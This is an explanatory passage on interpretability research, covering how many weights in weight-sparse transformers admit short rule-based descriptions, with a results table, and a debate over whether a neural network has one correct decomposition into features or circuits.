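A model may be unable to put some information into words. According to a listing in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, verbal explanations could miss most of what a model computes, even if they were entirely true.

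### How many single weights have a short description

Individual weights belong to the model in the sense that no interpretability tool created them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested how many weights have a short description of when they matter. It used two small transformers trained with 98–99% of their weights forced to zero, and two ordinary dense ones.

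For each sampled nonzero weight, they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write short rules for those tokens, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Restore it only where the rule does not apply, and measure again.

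A rule passed only if the tokens it applied to recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the remaining tokens recovered no more than 25%. It could apply to at most half of all tokens, which excludes rules such as "any token".

| Model | Weights that passed on new text | Weights that passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
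| dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse transformers, but the stricter test gave 15% and 9.6%. Either way, most nonzero weights had no reliable short description. Some may need rules in a richer language, since these rules could refer only to the tokens' text and not to their meaning. Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the sparse models always did better than the dense ones.

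A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but not how it affects the prediction, so the same rule could fit two weights that push the prediction in opposite directions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that the right description depends on the size of the unit. One neuron in the Python model responded mainly to numbers, but several of its nine nonzero input weights had narrower roles, such as responding to numbers with one, two or three digits.

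### Whether a network has one right decomposition

Some researchers write as though a network has one correct set of parts. Bereska and Gavves refer to "the true, disentangled features", and Sharkey and colleagues write of "carving neural networks at their joints" (both quoted by Williams and colleagues). Reasonable arguments support this view. A network is a definite object, and its response to any intervention is a matter of fact. When researchers build artificial data from known features, a tool can clearly get those features wrong. If real networks had no correct set of parts, it would also be hard to tell a failed decomposition from an alternative one.

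Williams and colleagues argue that the assumption that a network has a single right decomposition needs more support. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. An explanation of behavior can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another explanation describes how ion channels produce the firing. They think researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best decomposition for controlling a model's output may not be the best for detecting deception.

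A middle view is that a network can be described at several levels, but not every way of grouping the details is acceptable. Greenspan and colleagues hold a version of this view. They expect that there is no single canonical scheme, but they still want a tool's cutoff to be consistent with the model's own cutoff.

Feature splitting is a reason to doubt that an SAE will produce the one correct list of features. It is not strong evidence that no such list exists, because the SAE's training objective favors splitting regardless of what the model computes. But if a model used a direction for all scientists in one computation and a direction for Einstein in another, a complete list would have to include both, so its features would not all be at the same level of generality.

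Williams and colleagues argue that splitting is a problem only if one expects a single answer. A researcher studying how a model recognizes scientific topics may want the scientist latent, while one studying its knowledge of biographies may want the latent for Einstein. Choosing by purpose works when both latents describe something the model does. It does not justify using the latent for words starting with "S" that misses "short", because an ablation showed that the model uses the same direction to spell that word. Williams and colleagues could reject this latent because it leads to bad predictions, but the predictions are bad because of how the model works, which does not depend on anyone's purpose.

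The middle view fits this evidence best. On this view, scientists and Einstein can each have a latent if the model makes both distinctions, but people whom the model treats alike should not have separate latents. Finding out which distinctions a model makes is difficult. Interventions can settle individual cases, but nobody has established the finest level of detail that a large language model has learned.

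Circuits are a harder case because competing explanations can be equally detailed, as they were for the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Explanations at different levels of detail, such as accounts of cells and of organs, can both be true, but that isn't possible when two explanations conflict about the same step. Appealing to different purposes doesn't help much either, because the XOR explanations had the same purpose.

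Someone who believes in a single answer can reply that the tests were too weak. A further test can sometimes replace two rival circuits with one account in which either pathway is enough on its own. The middle view also has some support, because the copying mechanism that Makou and colleagues studied stayed much the same when the list of connections changed.

Moving to a coarser level would not resolve the XOR case, because the competing algorithms were already coarse. Further interventions might eliminate all but one, which would support the search for a single answer. If several survived every possible intervention, it would be unclear what could make one more correct than the others.
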